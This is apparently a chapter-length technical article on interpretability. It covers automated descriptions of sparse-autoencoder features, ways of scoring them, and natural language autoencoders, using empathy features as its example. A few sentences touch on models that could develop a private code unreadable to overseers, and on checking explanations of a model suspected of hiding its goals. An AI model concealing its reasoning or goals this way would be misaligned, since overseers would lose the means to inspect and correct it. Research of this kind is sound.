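| Dismissing emotions | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Everyone in the later conversations had already done the task at least once, so this comparison can't by itself separate the effect of coaching from that of practice. Comparing behaviour scores with those of the control group, which hardly changed, does separate them. On a combined score, the video raised performance by 0.55 standard deviations, the AI coach by 0.98 and the two together by 1.26. The coach also improved the separate scores for validation, elaboration, advice and dismissal, in the same directions as the shifts in the table. This agreement between two different methods is some evidence that the larger branches of the tree capture real differences between messages, even if particular descriptions are wrong.

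Part of the shift may still come from participants reusing the coach's phrases. They seldom copied a whole sentence the coach had suggested, but in 26 percent of conversations after AI coaching they reused at least one three-word sequence from its examples, such as "tell me more". One of the workplace features is described as responding to exactly those words. Its activity would rise if participants learned the phrase, even if they became no more curious about the other person.

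Testing so many features also raises the risk of false positives. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends that researchers who generate many features from text use formal tests designed for that many features. Kumar and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons when they tested individual themes, but their preregistered plan did not include the analysis of communication patterns.

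### Simulated AI supporters

The language models that played the supporter wrote much less varied messages than people did, as measured by novelty scores. Coaching did not make participants' messages much more uniform. Their median novelty stayed between 0.402 and 0.435 in every group and round, about twice the models' average.

Novelty comes directly from embeddings and doesn't show in what respect messages are alike. For that, the researchers placed the models' sentences in the human catalogue. These are some of the results, as percentages of all assignments:

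| Subcategory | People (random sample) | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating emotions | 10.8 | 24.2 | 30.4 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 15.3 | 19.8 | 21.4 | 22.3 | 17.8 |
| Affirming | 21.3 | 7.7 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Demonstrating availability | 7.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Giving advice | 18.9 | 23.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

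The models validated emotions two to three times as often as people did, and offered to be available less than half as often. The difference in affirming is harder to interpret because that subcategory contains the one-word replies, which people write but chatbots rarely do.

The researchers calculated the figures for the models from text embeddings rather than the autoencoders. They used a smaller OpenAI model to embed each sentence and the written descriptions, then assigned the sentence to the two closest descriptions. This method relies entirely on the descriptions, and it compares sentences from messages with statements about messages, which are different kinds of text. For example, "Have you talked to your manager?" resembles the descriptions of both a cognitive feature (asking whether the person has talked to someone) and a misattuned feature (mentioning a talk with a manager).

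The results for advice give a reason to doubt these assignments. GPT-4o scored the three newer models at a median of 1 out of 5 for unsolicited advice, the lowest possible score, yet 13 to 14 percent of the assignments for those models were to advice. The advice subcategory includes features described as encouraging people to take time with their emotions or to feel them without judgement. A sentence like "Give yourself time to feel this" may therefore be labelled as advice, although most listeners would take it as validation. GPT-4o may also miss gentle advice. Reading a sample of the labelled sentences would show which explanation is right.

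### A map of messages and a map of a model

Kumar and colleagues mapped human messages using an embedding model. GPT-4o took part in every conversation, but they didn't examine its activations. They used only the list of numbers that the embedding model returned for each sentence, not the model's inner layers. The features show which sentences this embedding model represents similarly, and a different one might group them differently.

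Someone could run the whole method on the replies of a chatbot that talks to people in distress, training the autoencoder on those replies from the start. This would show what kinds of supportive sentence the chatbot writes, how often it writes each kind, and whether the mix changes when the user is grieving instead of angry. It could also show that the chatbot follows a template, or that a new version gives more advice than the old one.

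This method would not show how a chatbot arrived at its words. Suppose one chatbot writes "I'm so sorry for your loss" whenever the word "died" appears, and another writes it after working out from an indirect message that the user is mourning. The two sentences are identical, so they have the same embedding and activate the same features. Improving the autoencoder or the descriptions would not help distinguish them. The method would also miss anything a chatbot had registered about the user's feelings but left out of its reply.

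Embeddings also tend not to separate sentences that do something from sentences about it. When Jiang and colleagues searched for texts in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text that discussed such problems, while features taken from a language model's activations returned one that repeated itself. This matters little in Kumar and colleagues' data, because every sentence came from someone in the role of supporter. But a chatbot also writes stories and summaries, so embeddings could easily group the sentence about the mayor who embraced a widow with real condolences.

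A map made from activations instead of embeddings can still describe only the messages, not the model that wrote them. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on activations of Llama 3.3 70B, but they had Llama read texts by other models. For each feature, they kept its highest strength anywhere in a text. They found, for instance, that Grok-4 asked for clarification of ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. Because the activations were Llama's, this finding is about Grok-4's writing and not its internal workings.

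Such a finding can still lead to an experiment on the writer. Jiang and colleagues noticed that answers to certain mathematics prompts in the training data of a model called Tulu 3 contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then gave Tulu 3 new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase. It used the phrase most when a problem had several parts and a named character, but also on some programming questions. Researchers could test a chatbot's condolences in the same way, by varying the details of the message it receives and recording which kinds of sentence it writes in response. This would show what triggers the behaviour, but not which features of the model produce it.

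The features describe the writer only if the activations are the writer's own. If Llama processes one of its replies after the full preceding conversation, it computes the same activations as when it generated the reply, because each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. If it processes the reply alone, the activations can differ because the earlier messages are missing.

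## How a description of a feature is generated

An autoencoder trained on a chatbot's activations can have millions of features, too many for people to describe. Researchers therefore have an explainer model write each feature's description from examples of text that activates it.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) first automated this for single neurons, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The prompt listed a text's tokens one per line, each with its activation. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues then adapted the method to autoencoder features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source version cheap enough for whole autoencoders. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, estimated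 that interpreting 1.5 million features costs about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### The standard procedure

The version by Paulo and colleagues has six steps.

1. Run the model on a corpus. They used 10 million tokens, in passages of 256.
2. Pass the activations through the autoencoder and record how strongly each feature is active on each token.
3. For each feature, pick examples. They used 40 snippets of 32 tokens, each containing at least one token on which the feature is active.
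4. Mark the active tokens with double angle brackets and list their strengths after the snippet.
5. Give the snippets to the explainer model, here Llama 3.1 70B, and ask for a concise account of the pattern they share.
6. Store the answer, usually one phrase, as the feature's description.

The prompt includes a worked example for the explainer model to imitate. In three snippets, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the answer given is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

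The corpus determines which features get a description. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent of the features were never active on the 10 million tokens, and another 15 percent were active at most 200 times. With a corpus closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1 percent were never active. A corpus with few conversations about bereavement would give the explainer model few examples for describing a feature specific to them.

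The length of the snippets also affects the description. Suppose a feature is active on "How are you holding up?" only if the user mentioned a death several messages earlier. A 32-token snippet would leave out that mention, and the explainer model would probably say the feature responds to polite questions. Paulo and colleagues expect their procedure to miss such long-range patterns and leave them for later work.

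Most of the descriptions are informative. When a judge model used them to decide whether a feature was active in a text, its median accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.51 with randomly assigned descriptions. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Llama as the explainer model did not raise the scores much, and descriptions by either model scored about as well as those written by a person. The choice of examples affected the scores more than the choice of explainer.

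### Which examples the explainer model sees

A description can be too narrow if the explainer model is shown only the snippets on which the feature is most active, although the pattern is clearest in those snippets. When given the strongest examples of one feature, the explainer model described a buffer, meaning something that separates or protects one thing from another. When given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The judge model's accuracy was 0.74 with the first description and 0.93 with the second.

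Drawing examples from the whole range can also make a description worse. For another feature, the strongest snippets led to a description about food and leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89. Snippets from the whole range led to a vague description about tokens near prepositions and articles, with an accuracy of 0.54, barely above chance. On average, though, Paulo and colleagues got better scores from the wider range.

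An explainer model could misdescribe a feature for condolences in the same way as the one for buffers. The feature's strongest examples might all be letters to mourners, but it might also activate more weakly on "We're sorry, this item is out of stock." Given only the letters, the explainer model would describe the feature as sympathy for the bereaved, although "apologetic phrases" would fit all the examples better.

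In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tell the explainer model which examples activate a feature strongly and which activate it weakly. They wanted readable reasons for a program's verdict that a text was written by AI. For each feature, they sort the documents in a corpus by the feature's highest activation in each one, divide them into groups of increasing strength, and add a group in which the feature is inactive. They then sample ten documents across the groups, crop each to about 20 tokens on either side of the strongest token, and mark every token whose activation exceeds a tenth of the feature's maximum.

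The prompt presents the snippets group by group and lists kinds of pattern to consider, such as punctuation marks, specific words, words in a particular context, situations and broad concepts. The explainer model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then writes a phrase of at most 20 words, up to three keywords and a three-sentence account that distinguishes strong from weak activity. Dugan and colleagues score only the phrase.

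In one of their examples, the feature is active on a slash in web links. The strongest groups contain links to papers on the preprint site arXiv, and the weakest group contains links to two other academic publishers. The description is "arxiv url path indicators", which leaves out the weakest group even though the prompt included it. Including the full range of activations in the prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that a short description will cover it.

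A description can also be too broad, because the explainer model isn't shown near misses. Dugan and colleagues imagine a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, the explainer model may describe the feature as the name Tom, and a check on the same corpus would not reveal the mistake. In an informal test, the researchers had language models turn some of their descriptions into search patterns. About half matched the feature's activity almost perfectly, and the rest matched too much text, to varying degrees. For a supposed empathy feature, useful near misses would include the shop's apology and the news report about the mayor who comforted a widow. Ten documents drawn from a general corpus are unlikely to include either.

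### Describing what a feature promotes

All the descriptions so far are input-side, which means they state what text activates a feature. An output-side description states what the model becomes more likely to write when the feature is active or when a researcher amplifies it. One way to find this is to apply the logit lens to the feature's direction and list the tokens whose scores the direction raises. Another is to amplify the feature while the model processes a text and record which next tokens become more likely, or what the model writes next.

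Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation. It had no simple description in terms of inputs, and the judge model's accuracy with its input-side description was only 0.6. They point out that an input-side description has to summarise everything the model computed before the feature became active, which may be complicated even if the effect on the output is simple. Across the features they tested, those with poor input-side scores tended to have slightly better output-side scores.

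*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) proposed two output-side methods and compared them with descriptions written from the examples that activate a feature most strongly. It tested how well each description predicted the feature's activity and the effect of amplifying it. Combining all three methods gave the best results on both tests. The output-side descriptions were often more abstract than the input-side ones, and in some cases the two together suggested a meaning that neither gave alone.

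### An example: "words related to empathy and sympathy"

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, gives both kinds of evidence for many of its entries. For example, feature 1404 in a layer 12 autoencoder for gemma-2b-it, a small Google chat model, has the description "words related to empathy and sympathy". Its page lists the ten tokens whose scores the feature's direction raises most and the ten whose scores it lowers most.

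| Promoted token | Change in score | Suppressed token | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| compassion | 0.95 | disagre | −0.85 |
| sympathy | 0.91 | accla | −0.81 |
| compassionate | 0.83 | gmbh | −0.81 |
| Compassion (no space before it) | 0.79 | apprehen | −0.81 |
| empathy | 0.78 | dises | −0.78 |
| Compassion (space before it) | 0.77 | indestru | −0.77 |
| mercy | 0.76 | affor | −0.77 |
| sympathetic | 0.70 | excru | −0.77 |
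| kindness | 0.70 | reluct | −0.76 |
| empathetic | 0.68 | Mua | −0.76 |

The promoted tokens, all names for compassion or for people who show it, support the description and make it more specific. None is a word that people typically use to comfort someone, such as "sorry", "loss" or "here". Someone writing to a friend whose dog has died would be unlikely to use the word "compassion", but a journalist praising a charity might. The list suggests that the feature represents the topic of compassion rather than the act of offering it, but ten tokens are too few to be sure, and the logit lens is only a rough guide in the middle of a model. The suppressed tokens add little, since most are the beginnings of unrelated longer words.

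The page also lists an activation density of 0.174 percent, which means the feature is active on about one token in 575. The ten promoted words together are far rarer than that in ordinary English, so if the density was measured on ordinary text, the feature is probably active on many other tokens too. These might be neighbouring words in passages about kindness, actual condolences, or something unrelated on which the feature is only weakly active. Example texts would help to decide, but the page shows only the notice "No Known Activations" in their place, even though a density above zero means the feature was active on some tokens.

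The agreement between the description and the promoted tokens may also be weaker evidence for the description than it seems. Neuronpedia's explainer models write some descriptions from example texts alone and others from both the texts and the promoted tokens. If the explainer model was given the tokens, they don't independently confirm its description.

### Agents that test and revise their descriptions

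A researcher would want to test feature 1404 on a few sentences. If it is active on "The judge showed mercy" but not on "I'm so sorry about your dog", the description should mention vocabulary, not comfort. Several recent systems have language models run such experiments.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four roles. An explainer drafts several candidate descriptions from strongly activating text, and a designer writes new text to test them. An analyzer then examines how active the feature is on the new text, and a reviewer accepts, rejects or refines each candidate. These steps repeat until the reviewer accepts one. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) also uses an agent to test competing descriptions with targeted prompts. It reports better descriptions than a single pass produces,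 both for Gemma 2 models and for the neurons of another kind of network.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) extended the approach to outputs. Its agent, DAFI, writes an input-side description, an output-side description and a "functional" one that connects the two. In the paper's example, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so its function is to lead from cats to affectionate language. DAFI scores all three descriptions, chooses which one to revise or what further evidence to collect, and repeats this for up to ten rounds.

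For the input-side score, a language model writes some texts that fit the description and others that nearly fit but should leave the feature inactive. If A is the share of fitting texts on which the feature is active and B is the share of near misses on which it is inactive, then

input score = 2AB / (A + B)

Describing feature 1404 as "kind words" might give A = 0.5 and B = 0.9, for a score of 0.64. The score is low unless both shares are high, so a description can't score well just by being broad.

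The output score is the share of the promoted tokens that the description covers, weighted by how much the feature raises each one, minus a penalty for suppressed tokens that the description wrongly includes. Liu and colleagues measure these changes by amplifying the feature, but this example uses values from Neuronpedia. The changes for feature 1404's ten promoted tokens add up to 7.87. "Words for compassion" covers all ten and none of the suppressed tokens, so it scores 1. "Emotional words" also covers all ten, but a judge might count the suppressed tokens "apprehen", "excru" and "reluct" as emotional too. The penalty would then be (0.81 + 0.77 + 0.76) / 7.87, or about 0.30, which leaves a score of 0.70.

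Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE, Token Change (one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output-side methods), and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The features came from Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Features tested | Input score | Output score | Tokens used per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | 0.80 million |
| Token Change | 100 | – | 27.8% | 0.005 million |
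| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 0.76 million |

DAFI scores 13.1 points higher than SAGE and 38.9 higher than Token Change, but not all of this gain comes from testing and revising. Its first drafts, written from Neuronpedia's example texts, already had an input score of 82.1 percent, so revision added about nine points. DAFI also uses these same scores to guide its revisions and keeps the best round, whereas Token Change has no such feedback. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the descriptions more closely to the test.

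A description can also get a high input score while being too narrow, as in the buffer example. Suppose a feature is active on both condolences and pleas for mercy in court, but its description mentions only condolences. The description could still score 100 percent, because the feature would be active on the test condolences and inactive on near misses such as thank-you notes. The formula doesn't require the language model to include courtroom pleas in the test.

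Liu and colleagues examined 215 features whose input and output descriptions had both passed their tests. The input and output differed in meaning for 70.7 percent of these features, which is the most useful result for a map of empathy. The two meanings were still related for 63.7 percent of the 215 features, while the researchers found no connection for the other 7 percent. One feature with related meanings was active on mentions of tourism and promoted place names such as Malibu and Puglia. One with unrelated meanings was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

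Neuronpedia describes another feature as "Isolation and individualism". DAFI found that it was active on "alone" and that amplifying it promoted "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" and "terrible". A researcher who saw only Neuronpedia's description might classify the feature as understanding loneliness, although amplifying it makes harsh words more likely. The figure of 70.7 percent comes from one small model, and a language model helped to sort the pairs, so it may not hold elsewhere. It is still a good reason not to infer a feature's effect on a chatbot's writing from the text that activates it.

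### Describing a feature from its direction

Apart from the logit lens, which gives only a list of tokens, the methods so far need texts on which to run the model. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, dispense with them once training is finished. They take a feature's direction, add it to the activations of a language model that is reading a fixed request for an explanation, and let the model write the description. At each of a few token positions, the activation h becomes

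h′ = h + αnv

where v is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α sets the strength, normally 0.2. This is the same operation as steering, but its purpose is to make the model name the direction.

An ordinary model can hardly do this, so Meng and colleagues trained the layers above the point where they add the direction. As training targets they used up to 48,000 descriptions from Neuronpedia, which a language model had filtered for quality. They then had a judge model compare the new descriptions with Neuronpedia's for features held out from training. These are the results for their best version, based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3:

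| Held-out features | Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that met the standard for training data | 1.6% | 52.3% |
| 1,000 that met a stricter standard | 1.2% | 56.1% |
| 200 from the start of the autoencoder's list that met the stricter standard | 2.5% | 80.5% |

Agreement was lower for smaller models and for most later layers, and was as low as 4 percent for a late layer of the smallest model.

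The gain over the untrained model is large, but Meng and colleagues acknowledge that it measures agreement with other descriptions rather than correctness. If Neuronpedia's descriptions label talk about compassion as compassion, a model trained on them may learn the same mistake. All the test features also had descriptions good enough to pass the filter, so the results don't apply to features that are hard to describe.

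Neuronpedia's description is not always the better one when the two disagree. For one feature, Neuronpedia gives "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model gives "forever", which is the token in all the strongest examples. When Meng and colleagues added the direction for coffee to the one for love and enthusiasm, the trained model wrote "love of coffee". This suggests that it responds to the directions themselves and doesn't merely repeat phrases typical of its training data. The trained model's main practical advantage is speed, because describing the features of a new autoencoder for the same layer requires neither another run over a corpus nor further training.

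### Natural language autoencoders

A feature is only one part of an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for putting a whole activation into words without first splitting it into features. The method uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a few short fragments of text about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text. The text replaces the list of active features that a sparse autoencoder would use.

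Training improves both copies together. The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared distance between the rebuilt activation and the original, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when that distance is smaller. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, the researchers can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate, so they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

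This goal alone wouldn't make the text readable, because the two copies could learn to use a private code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes two safeguards. Before the joint training, the verbalizer is trained on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. During the joint training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's style close to the one it learned from those summaries.

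The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, and h̄ is the average activation. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. For three Claude models, the value was about 0.6 to 0.8, so a few lines of English preserved much of what distinguishes one activation from another.

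Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) object that a text can identify an activation without explaining it. In their example, a text lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and interprets the state as a decision by the model to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the listed words to find the right activation. If so, deleting the interpretation, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the edit changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

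Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims about the input from the explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, so truth about the input does help. But removing false claims related to the input also worsened it more than removing unrelated ones, which suggests that a false claim can help the reconstruction if it is close to the subject. The differences were noisy, and the share of invented details stayed about the same throughout training. None of the claims concerned what the model was doing with the input, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about claims such as "deciding to soften bad news".

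The best available reply comes from other experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who edited explanations and used the results to steer the model. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the explanation included a plan to end it with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another test, the explanation described how the model's answers would be graded, and changing "rewarded" to "penalized" changed those answers. So at least some words in an explanation correspond to things that affect the output.

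Šekrst and Geld accept these results but credit them to the steering, which tested the explanation independently of the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly recommend treating explanations as hypotheses, looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means. The two sides still disagree about cases where confirmation is hard to get, such as a model suspected of hiding its goals. Šekrst and Geld propose separating an explanation's claims that identify a state from its claims about the state's role, and marking the claims about its role as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.

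The objection also applies to ordinary feature descriptions. Bills and colleagues warned that a description may predict a neuron's activity because it captures something correlated with what the neuron does. But a fluent paragraph can easily include claims about what the model is doing, which a phrase such as "words related to empathy and sympathy" does not.

Suppose a natural language autoencoder, applied to the colon before a chatbot's reply about the dead dog, produced this text: "The user's dog has died. The model is about to comfort them, because it shares their sadness." Anyone can check the first claim against the user's message and the second against the reply that follows, but neither can be used to check whether the model shares the user's sadness. Steering could show whether the model's internal state affects the wording of the reply, but not that the model is sad.

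## How a description is checked against text

Neuronpedia lists two descriptions for feature 2403 of a layer 6 autoencoder for GPT-2 small. One explainer model wrote "phrases related to empathy and support for others", and another wrote that the feature responds to the word "and". GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so this is only an illustration. Anyone who collects empathy features by searching descriptions for "empathy" would find this one and would need to check which description is right.

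The usual way to check a feature's description is to give a judge model the description and some texts, without the activations, and have it predict where the feature is active. Tests differ in what the judge model predicts and, more importantly, in which texts it receives.

### Two descriptions of one feature

Neuronpedia's page for feature 2403 shows no example texts, so the counts below are invented. Suppose a researcher collects 50 snippets that activate the feature and 50 that don't, then uses a judge model to mark which snippets fit each description.

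| Description | Active snippets that fit | Inactive snippets that fit | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy and support | 10 of 50 | 2 of 50 | (0.20 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.58 |
| The word "and" | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | (1.00 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.80 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active snippets that fit the description and the share of inactive snippets that don't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the empathy description scores barely above that.

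The "and" description fits better, but it is still too broad. According to Neuronpedia, the feature is active on 0.422 percent of tokens. "And" makes up roughly 2.5 percent of the words in ordinary English, so the feature can be active on at most about one "and" in six. The tokens that its direction promotes include "hopefully", "thereby", "thus" and "consequently", which often follow "and" when the second half of a sentence gives a result. A better description might be "the word 'and' before a result or a hoped-for benefit", as in "We raised £400, and hopefully it will help the family." Sentences like this are common in texts about helping people, which may be why an explainer model described the feature as being about empathy.

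The ranking of the two descriptions also depends on the choice of score. In ordinary text, inactive snippets far outnumber active ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 snippets are active, and keep the same invented rates as before. The "and" description then fits all 100 active snippets and 360 inactive ones, so its precision, the share of fitting snippets that are active, is 22 percent. The empathy description fits 20 active snippets and 36 inactive ones, so its precision is 36 percent. The empathy description has the higher precision even though it fits only a fifth of the active snippets.

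### What the judge model predicts

Four tests are in common use.

| Test | The judge model's task | Score | Error that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's strength on every token | Pearson correlation with the real strengths | The feature is inactive on rare texts that fit |
| Detection | Decide whether the feature is active anywhere in a snippet | Accuracy, or how well the answers separate active from inactive snippets | Right topic, wrong token |
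| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the active ones | As for detection | Right token, wrong context |
| Quantile prediction | Predict how strongly a document activates the feature, by group | Spearman correlation with the real groups | Wrong order among the weak examples |

A feature might be active on "sorry" in the sentence "I'm so sorry about your dog". In simulation, the judge model has to predict a high number for "sorry" and zeros elsewhere. In detection, it only has to classify the sentence as one that activates the feature. In fuzzing, it might get the sentence twice, once with "sorry" marked and once with "about" marked, and it has to accept the first marking and reject the second.

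Bills and colleagues introduced simulation for neurons. For autoencoder features, Paulo and colleagues prefer detection and fuzzing, partly because they take less compute. A feature is also inactive on nearly all text, so telling active from inactive snippets matters more than predicting exactly how active the feature is. They recommend both tests together. The description "the word 'sorry'" could do well on fuzzing even if the feature is active only on condolences, because the judge model would recognise the marked word. It would do worse on detection, because the judge model would wrongly expect the feature to be active on "Sorry I'm late" too.

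Paulo and colleagues also propose two tests that don't involve asking the judge model questions. One uses the description as a search query and checks whether its text embedding is closer to those of active snippets than to those of inactive ones. The other, surprisal scoring, checks whether a language model predicts active snippets better after reading the description. Surprisal scores agreed least with the other scores.

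Quantile prediction is the test that Dugan and colleagues use for their detector of AI-written text. The judge model sorts 50 documents into groups, from inactive to most active. The score is the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of documents and d is the difference between a document's real and predicted rank, assuming no ties. In another invented example, a feature is described as "condolences", and its real order from weakest to strongest is a thank-you note, an out-of-stock notice, an apology for a late reply, a condolence card and a letter to a mourner. A judge model would probably place the last two correctly but have to guess the rest. If it predicts the order notice, apology, thank-you note, card, letter, the differences are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, and ρ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. This equals the threshold above which Dugan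 and colleagues treat a feature as interpretable, even though the judge model ranked the thank-you note, on which the feature is inactive, above both the notice and the apology.

### High scores for inaccurate descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about such scores in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They tested 300 descriptions that Bills and colleagues had generated for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those strings fit the description.

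On average, the neurons were active on 64 percent of the strings that fit their descriptions, and 50 percent of the strings that activated them fit the descriptions. One neuron, described as "days of the week", was active on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday". Across the 300 descriptions, the combined score on this test had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. A weak correlation is partly expected because all the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, but it means that a higher simulation score within that range did not indicate a better description.

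Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy using the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues computed the simulation score from ten snippets, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The five strongest all contain "2000", so the description predicts their activations correctly. The error affects the score only if at least one of the random snippets contains "2001". If one snippet in a thousand does, the chance of drawing one among the five is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about half a percent. The description can therefore get a perfect score even though the neuron is inactive on half of what it covers.

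The error rates apply to single neurons in an old model, and autoencoder features are usually cleaner, but the argument about sampling applies to both. A feature that is active on condolences but not on encouragement could pass with the description "condolences and encouragement", because random web text rarely contains either.

Choosing only the strongest examples also hides the opposite error, in which a feature is active on text that its description doesn't cover. Feature 33502, from another layer 6 autoencoder for GPT-2 small, has a description on Neuronpedia that mentions "empathy, compassion, and sympathy", but it is active on 11.1 percent of tokens. If those tokens fell at random, about 98 percent of 32-token snippets would contain at least one, and a far smaller share of ordinary text concerns empathy. The description may still fit the strongest examples. The tokens the feature promotes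 include "sympathy", and the two it promotes most are "towards" and "toward", as in "compassion towards strangers". A researcher could set a threshold and claim only that strong activity indicates empathy, but this would leave the weaker activity unexplained, even though it also contributes to the rebuilt activations.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four scores instead of one, so that a description can't hide a weakness behind a strength.

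- Clarity compares the feature's activity on texts that a language model wrote from the description with its activity on random texts.
- Responsiveness uses existing texts, which a judge model rates as clearly, partly or not at all expressing the described concept. It compares the feature's activity on the clear cases with its activity on texts that lack the concept.
- Purity uses the same ratings to check whether strong activity occurs only on texts with the concept.
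- Faithfulness measures how far steering with the feature makes the model write about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2p − 1|, where p is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept activates the feature more than the text without it. If p is 80 percent, the score is 0.6. For purity, the texts are ranked from strongest to weakest activation. Each text with the concept gets a value, which is the share of texts with the concept among that text and those ranked above it. Purity is the average of these values. If the first, second and fourth of four texts have the concept, purity is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or 0.92.

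Puri and colleagues took a thousand random features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and scored both Neuronpedia's descriptions of them and new ones generated with their own prompts.

| Descriptions | Features in the autoencoder | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
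| Puri and colleagues | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Of the three text scores, clarity is the lowest in every row. A description can be roughly accurate but too vague for a language model to write the right texts from it. For instance, one feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", and its description was "belt". That was close enough for existing texts, but a language model asked to write about belts would mostly write about clothing. The larger autoencoder's features were harder to describe, perhaps because they divide concepts more finely.

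The four scores also confirm that a high simulation score can be misleading. Puri and colleagues took descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and compared the 10% with the highest simulation scores to the whole sample. The top 10% had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness, and lower purity.

Puri and colleagues calculate responsiveness and purity after discarding the texts that the judge model rates as partly expressing the concept. This is a weakness when testing an empathy description, because the shop's apology and the story about the mayor who comforted a widow could easily get that rating, and the test would then leave out the texts that matter most. The judge model is also least reliable on partial cases. GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93 percent of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, 79 percent of those it rated as clearly expressing it, and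 45 percent of those it rated as partly expressing it.

### Texts written for the test

Newly written texts can test a description on cases that are rare in a corpus. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples in which Neuronpedia's descriptions failed completely. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description did not activate it. A more accurate description named the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia described another feature as "third-person singular verbs", but it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

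When a feature stays inactive on text that fits its description, the description may be wrong, or the feature may be unreliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates these possibilities by testing features without using descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini received 15 snippets that activated a feature, each with ten tokens on either side of the active one, and wrote ten new texts with the same properties. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. In effect, the new texts stand in for texts that fit a perfect description.

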